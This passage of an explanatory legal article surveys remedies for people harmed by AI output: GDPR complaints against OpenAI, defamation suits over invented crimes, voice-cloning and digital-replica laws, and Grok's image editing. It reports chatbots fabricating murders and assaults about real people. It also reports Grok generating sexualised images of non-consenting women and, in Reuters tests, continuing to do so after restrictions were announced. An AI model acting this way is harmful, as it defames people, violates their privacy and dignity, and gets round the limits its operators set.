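noyb filed that complaint in Austria in April 2024, and the case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows how it moved. In May, the Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement and warned that it would otherwise send the case to Ireland. OpenAI answered Schrems's access request in June, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September, the authority concluded that the case was not Austria's alone. The DPC passed it to a complaint-handling unit the following January. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its cases, still showed it as pending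 two years and five months after filing.

The third claimant is Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man about whom ChatGPT generated a false claim that he had murdered two of his sons. According to noyb's complaint of March 2025, he wrote to OpenAI and received a template reply. noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate answers about him. It also asked the authority to restrict the use of his data during the investigation.

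ChatGPT had already stopped repeating the story. noyb attributes this to a new version that searches the web when someone asks about a person, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*. Holmen and noyb still worry that false information about him remains in the model. The model may contain no record of the murders, but it could invent them again without web search. The DPC now leads this case too, and noyb lists it as pending after a year and eight months. The last entry in noyb's log is from June 2025.

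### How Ireland's authority settles complaints

A fourth complaint against OpenAI did reach a resolution. The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) concerns an unnamed person who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all their personal data in its training sets. Dissatisfied with the answer, they complained to the Dutch authority in October. It transferred the complaint to the DPC six months later, and the DPC first wrote to OpenAI in September 2024, almost a year after the person had complained. Three weeks later, OpenAI sent the person a copy of the data it held and further information about training.

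They were still dissatisfied and also objected to the use of their data for training. OpenAI replied that its training data are not indexed by person. It said it could search for a specific verified item, such as an email address, but had not found theirs. It promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

The DPC asked the complainant to say by a set date if this was not enough. It heard nothing, so it treated the complaint as settled and withdrawn. At this stage, Hanna would have to answer the letter even if she had already explained her objections twice. She should also ask which details the provider will filter, because a search for her email address would not find a staff page that gives only her name and home town.

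Most complaints that reach the Data Protection Commission (DPC) this way end in a settlement. Of the 208 cross-border complaints it concluded in 2025, 163 ended amicably and only six in a decision, according to Mondaq's *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2025*. A settlement can suit someone who wants one sentence removed, since the provider can agree to a filter without admitting that the law requires it, but it leaves the next claimant without a ruling to cite. The queue is also growing, as the DPC received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734.

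From April 2027, a new EU regulation will generally limit authorities' new cross-border investigations to 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex ones. Until then, Hanna's main protection against delay is Article 78 of the GDPR, which lets her take an authority to court if it doesn't tell her within three months how her complaint is progressing.

### Why a Rome court annulled Italy's fine

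In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained its models without a valid legal basis and had not informed people properly. The Court of Rome (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without examining any of these findings.

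The case depended on when OpenAI gained an establishment in the EU. It had none when ChatGPT launched in 2022, so every national authority could act against it. The Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 and opened formal penalty proceedings in January 2024. Three weeks later, on 15 February, the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment. The Garante continued anyway and imposed the fine nine months later.

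The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion on what happens when a company sets up its main establishment while a case is open. According to PPC Land (2026), the court read the opinion to mean that pending cases must move to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. The Garante argued that this requirement applied only to continuing violations and that it could still punish violations that ended before February 2024. The judge rejected the distinction because a court would have to examine the violations before it could decide which authority could investigate them.

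The court did not decide OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, so the ruling doesn't mean that OpenAI's training was lawful. In *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the DPC to take up the alleged violations. It also notes that other national authorities had already sent their files to Ireland, which the court took as support for its reading.

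Olejnik and noyb had tried to keep their cases out of Ireland. They argued that OpenAI makes the important decisions about ChatGPT in the United States, so its Irish office should not determine which authority is responsible. noyb called that office "pro forma" and pointed out that most of the staff it could find there worked in sales and customer support. The argument has some merit, but the Rome court treated the DPC's formal recognition as decisive. If Poland's authority issued a decision against OpenAI now, the company could challenge it on the same ground.

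Authorities have achieved more by pressing companies than by fining them. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits Italy's temporary ban with getting OpenAI to introduce a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks within weeks. In 2024, the DPC got Meta to pause its plans to train on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed them almost a year later, with an easier way to object and output filters. noyb lists six of its eleven complaints about that training as lost, although Meta had made changes under pressure from the DPC. None of these changes corrected a false statement about a particular person.

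### Suing in Europe

Under Article 79, Hanna can sue the provider directly in the country where she lives, without waiting for an authority to act. To get compensation, she has to prove harm as well as a violation. A patient who cancelled after reading about the conviction would be good evidence of harm. The court could also order the provider to stop making the statement. But a lawsuit costs money, and if she loses, she may have to pay the provider's legal fees.

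National laws on reputation can be faster. German courts often decide applications for preliminary injunctions within weeks. In September 2025, the Regional Court of Hamburg issued one against xAI after Grok claimed on X that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The court treated the false claim as xAI's own statement. The order prohibited the claim but let xAI decide how to prevent it, so a filter could be enough, without any change to the model's weights.

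### Privacy claims in California

Since January 2025, California's Consumer Privacy Act has specified that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". This settled by statute a question that European authorities had to argue about. A provider covered by the act therefore can't reject a Californian's request merely because the information is in a model.

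The rights are narrower than in Europe. The right to deletion covers information that the business collected from the person, which would exclude a staff page found on the web. The act also excludes much publicly available information. The right to correction is more promising against a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime, because it covers inaccurate information that a business maintains about a person. But a provider could argue that it doesn't "maintain" a sentence that its model generates anew each time.

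The company has 45 days to respond and can extend this to 90. If it refuses, the person can complain to the state's privacy agency or its attorney general, who can seek penalties and court orders. The person can't sue the company directly for ignoring a deletion or correction request.

### Defamation in American courts

Defamation seems the natural claim for a person whom a model falsely accuses of a crime. The claimant usually has to show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement to someone else, and was at fault. A public figure in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This test is hard to apply to a model's output because no employee of the provider read the statement before the user did.

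Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly stated that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because Walters had not proved any fault and had suffered no damage. The journalist soon realised that the accusation was false and never published it, so it did Walters no harm. The judge also thought that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors, would not have taken the output as fact.

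Several of these reasons would be weaker in Hanna's case. Unlike the journalist, her patients don't have the court file, and one of them may book with someone else. She would also have told the provider that the accusation was false, so if the chatbot kept repeating it, the provider could no longer claim ignorance. Sending the provider a clear correction with evidence is therefore worthwhile even if a refusal seems likely.

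Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further than Walters. He sued Google in Delaware for $15 million in October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025). Claims Journal (2026) reports that Google's chatbot Bard allegedly spread false accusations of sexual assault against Starbuck, offered arguments for his execution and linked him to a white supremacist. Google responded that Starbuck had not named anyone who saw or believed the statements, or shown actual malice.

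On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), calling the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law". Starbuck can continue his suit, but he still has to prove his case. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) points out that Delaware's courts let claims through at this stage unusually easily. In it, the law professor Eugene Volokh and his host also discuss why Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts, doesn't cover text that a company's own AI generates.

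In April 2025, Starbuck had sued Meta over similar statements. They settled in August, and he then began advising Meta on political bias in AI. Few claimants could expect such an offer. As of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to TechYes' *Anti-diversity activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google now*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

A person who wins a defamation suit in the United States mostly gets money. Courts there are reluctant to order anyone not to speak, although some will prohibit a statement that a court has already found false. Google says it addressed most of the Bard errors in 2023, two years before Starbuck sued, and it has since replaced Bard with Gemini. Sometimes the threat of a lawsuit is enough to make a provider add a filter, as it was for Brian Hood.

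### When a company imitates a voice

A sound-alike narrator says nothing false about Hanna, so defamation law wouldn't help her. In many American states, the right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their identity. Two cases from before generative AI still define much of the law on voices.

In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in a car commercial. When she declined, it hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. A federal appeals court held in 1988 that advertisers may not deliberately imitate a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product, and a jury later awarded Midler $400,000. Tom Waits won a similar case over a crisps advertisement, and in 1992 the same appeals court upheld his award of $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. Each singer waited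 about four years after the advertisement for these outcomes.

Both singers were famous and were deliberately imitated. Hanna was known only to listeners in one region. If the audio app's maker hired an actress who spoke in her natural voice, Hanna probably couldn't prove imitation either.

A New York case is closer to the position of ordinary people. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, a voice-generation company, in May 2024. They had sold recordings through the freelance website Fiverr to buyers who worked for Lovo. They say the buyers told Lehrman his recordings were for academic research and told Sage hers were test scripts for radio advertisements. Lovo allegedly sold clones of both voices under other names.

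In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a federal judge ruled in July 2025 that two voice actors could pursue claims against Lovo, an AI voice company, for breach of contract, deceptive business practices and violation of New York's civil rights law. That law protects a person's voice against unauthorised commercial use, even if the person isn't famous. The judge dismissed the actors' trademark claims. He also dismissed most of their copyright claims, because copyright in a recording doesn't cover new audio that merely imitates it. The ruling did not order Lovo to change its model.

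Claims about training are harder to fit into these laws because they don't depend on imitation. Google and Meta have asked courts to dismiss the 2026 suits by book narrators and others, MediaPost reported. David Greene's claim, which concerns a product's output, survived a similar challenge in October.

A claimant who only wants a voice removed may do better with publicity than with a lawsuit. OpenAI withdrew its Sky voice within a week of the GPT-4o demonstration, although Scarlett Johansson had not sued. Few private people could attract as much attention as she did.

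### Laws on digital replicas

Legislators have begun to regulate AI imitations, usually called digital replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice against unauthorized use, including simulation. People can seek damages and a court order to stop the use. They can also sue a company that distributes a tool whose main purpose is to produce particular people's voices or likenesses without permission. That could apply to a website that offers celebrity clones, but probably not to a general speech generator that some users abuse.

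One California law makes certain contract terms unenforceable if they let a company replace a performer's work with a digital replica but don't describe the intended uses reasonably clearly. Another protects deceased celebrities against unauthorised replicas in films and sound recordings. Illinois extended its right of publicity to digital replicas in 2025.

Members of both parties in Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES Act in April 2025. It would give everyone in the United States a right over realistic replicas of their voice and appearance. Platforms would have to remove a replica after a notice, and companies could be liable for products designed mainly to make unauthorised ones. The bill will expire if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

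Denmark's approach would be more useful to Hanna if her own country adopted it. In 2025, the Danish government proposed amending the Copyright Act to let anyone, famous or not, object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their face or voice without consent. The right would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody. The main remedy would be removal, and people could seek compensation under existing Danish rules. The government originally planned for the change to take effect in March 2026, but a claimant would need to check the final text and date before relying on the draft.

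The Danish proposal covers what people publish, so it wouldn't require a provider to remove a face or voice from a model. It also wouldn't cover an actress's natural voice that listeners mistake for Hanna's, because that voice isn't a digital imitation of her.

### Intimate images and the Take It Down Act

The strongest new American remedy is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic fakes. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the images show an adult and three if they show a child.

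Since 19 May 2026, social networks and similar platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The person has to identify the image, state in good faith that they did not consent, and sign the request. The platform must then make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, enforces these duties. The act doesn't give the person a right to sue a platform that fails to comply.

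A 48-hour deadline is much better than the month allowed under the GDPR. But the duty begins only once someone has published the picture, and it applies to the platform that carries it. The generator's provider doesn't have to change anything, so the same user can make another picture the next day. An EU directive on violence against women requires governments to make sharing such fakes a crime by June 2027.

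### How Grok's image editing changed

In late December 2025, users of X found that they could reply to a photograph of a woman and tell Grok to show her in a bikini or see-through clothes. Grok posted the result publicly under her picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 pictures from an 11-day period and estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in that time, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

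Asking xAI for help one picture at a time would have been hopeless at that rate. Governments instead acted against the service as a whole:

- On 9 January 2026, after several governments had protested, X limited Grok's image generation in replies to paying subscribers.
- Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days.
- On 12 January, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act.
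- On 14 January, California's attorney general announced an investigation into xAI. X announced the same day that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

The last restriction applied to all users, including paying ones, so women no longer had to find a picture and report it before X did anything. The countries that had blocked Grok lifted their blocks within a few weeks, after the company gave them assurances.

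X described the change as "technological measures" and did not say that xAI had retrained the model. Tests by Reuters suggest that the measures were incomplete. In January, nine Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues to Grok and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests just after the announcement and 29 of 43 later in the month. Reuters found that the public Grok account had stopped producing such images in large numbers, but the chatbot still made them in private.

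Regulators and lawmakers continued to act after the announcement. The European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The DPC began a separate GDPR inquiry in February. In January, the US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let people sue those who make or share sexual fakes of them.

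The pressure worked quickly because a block or a large fine would affect the whole product, and because officials could see the pictures on X. A false sentence that a chatbot shows to one patient at a time is much harder to notice. The newly announced restriction did not delete existing pictures of the women or compensate anyone.

The table compares the AI cases by time and by what happened to the model.

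| Case | What the claimant got | Time | Did the model change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olejnik, Poland | An offer to block his name | No published decision three years after his request | OpenAI offered a filter, not a correction |
| Schrems, Austria and Ireland | An incomplete answer about his data, according to noyb | Pending after 2 years and 5 months | OpenAI said it could not correct the date |
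| Holmen, Norway and Ireland | No order, though the false story stopped | Pending after 1 year and 8 months | OpenAI released a new version with web search, for all users |
| Unnamed person, Netherlands and Ireland | A copy of their data and a promise about future training | 17 months from request to promise | Not the existing models |
| Walters v. OpenAI | Nothing | Nearly 2 years | No order |
| Starbuck v. Google | Permission to continue | 9 months to the first major ruling | Google says it had addressed most of the errors in 2023 |
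| Starbuck v. Meta | A settlement and an advisory role | About 4 months | Terms not public |
| Lehrman v. Lovo | Permission to continue with some claims | 14 months to that ruling | No order |
| People in Grok's images | A restriction for all users | About 3 weeks | X announced blocks and did not mention retraining |
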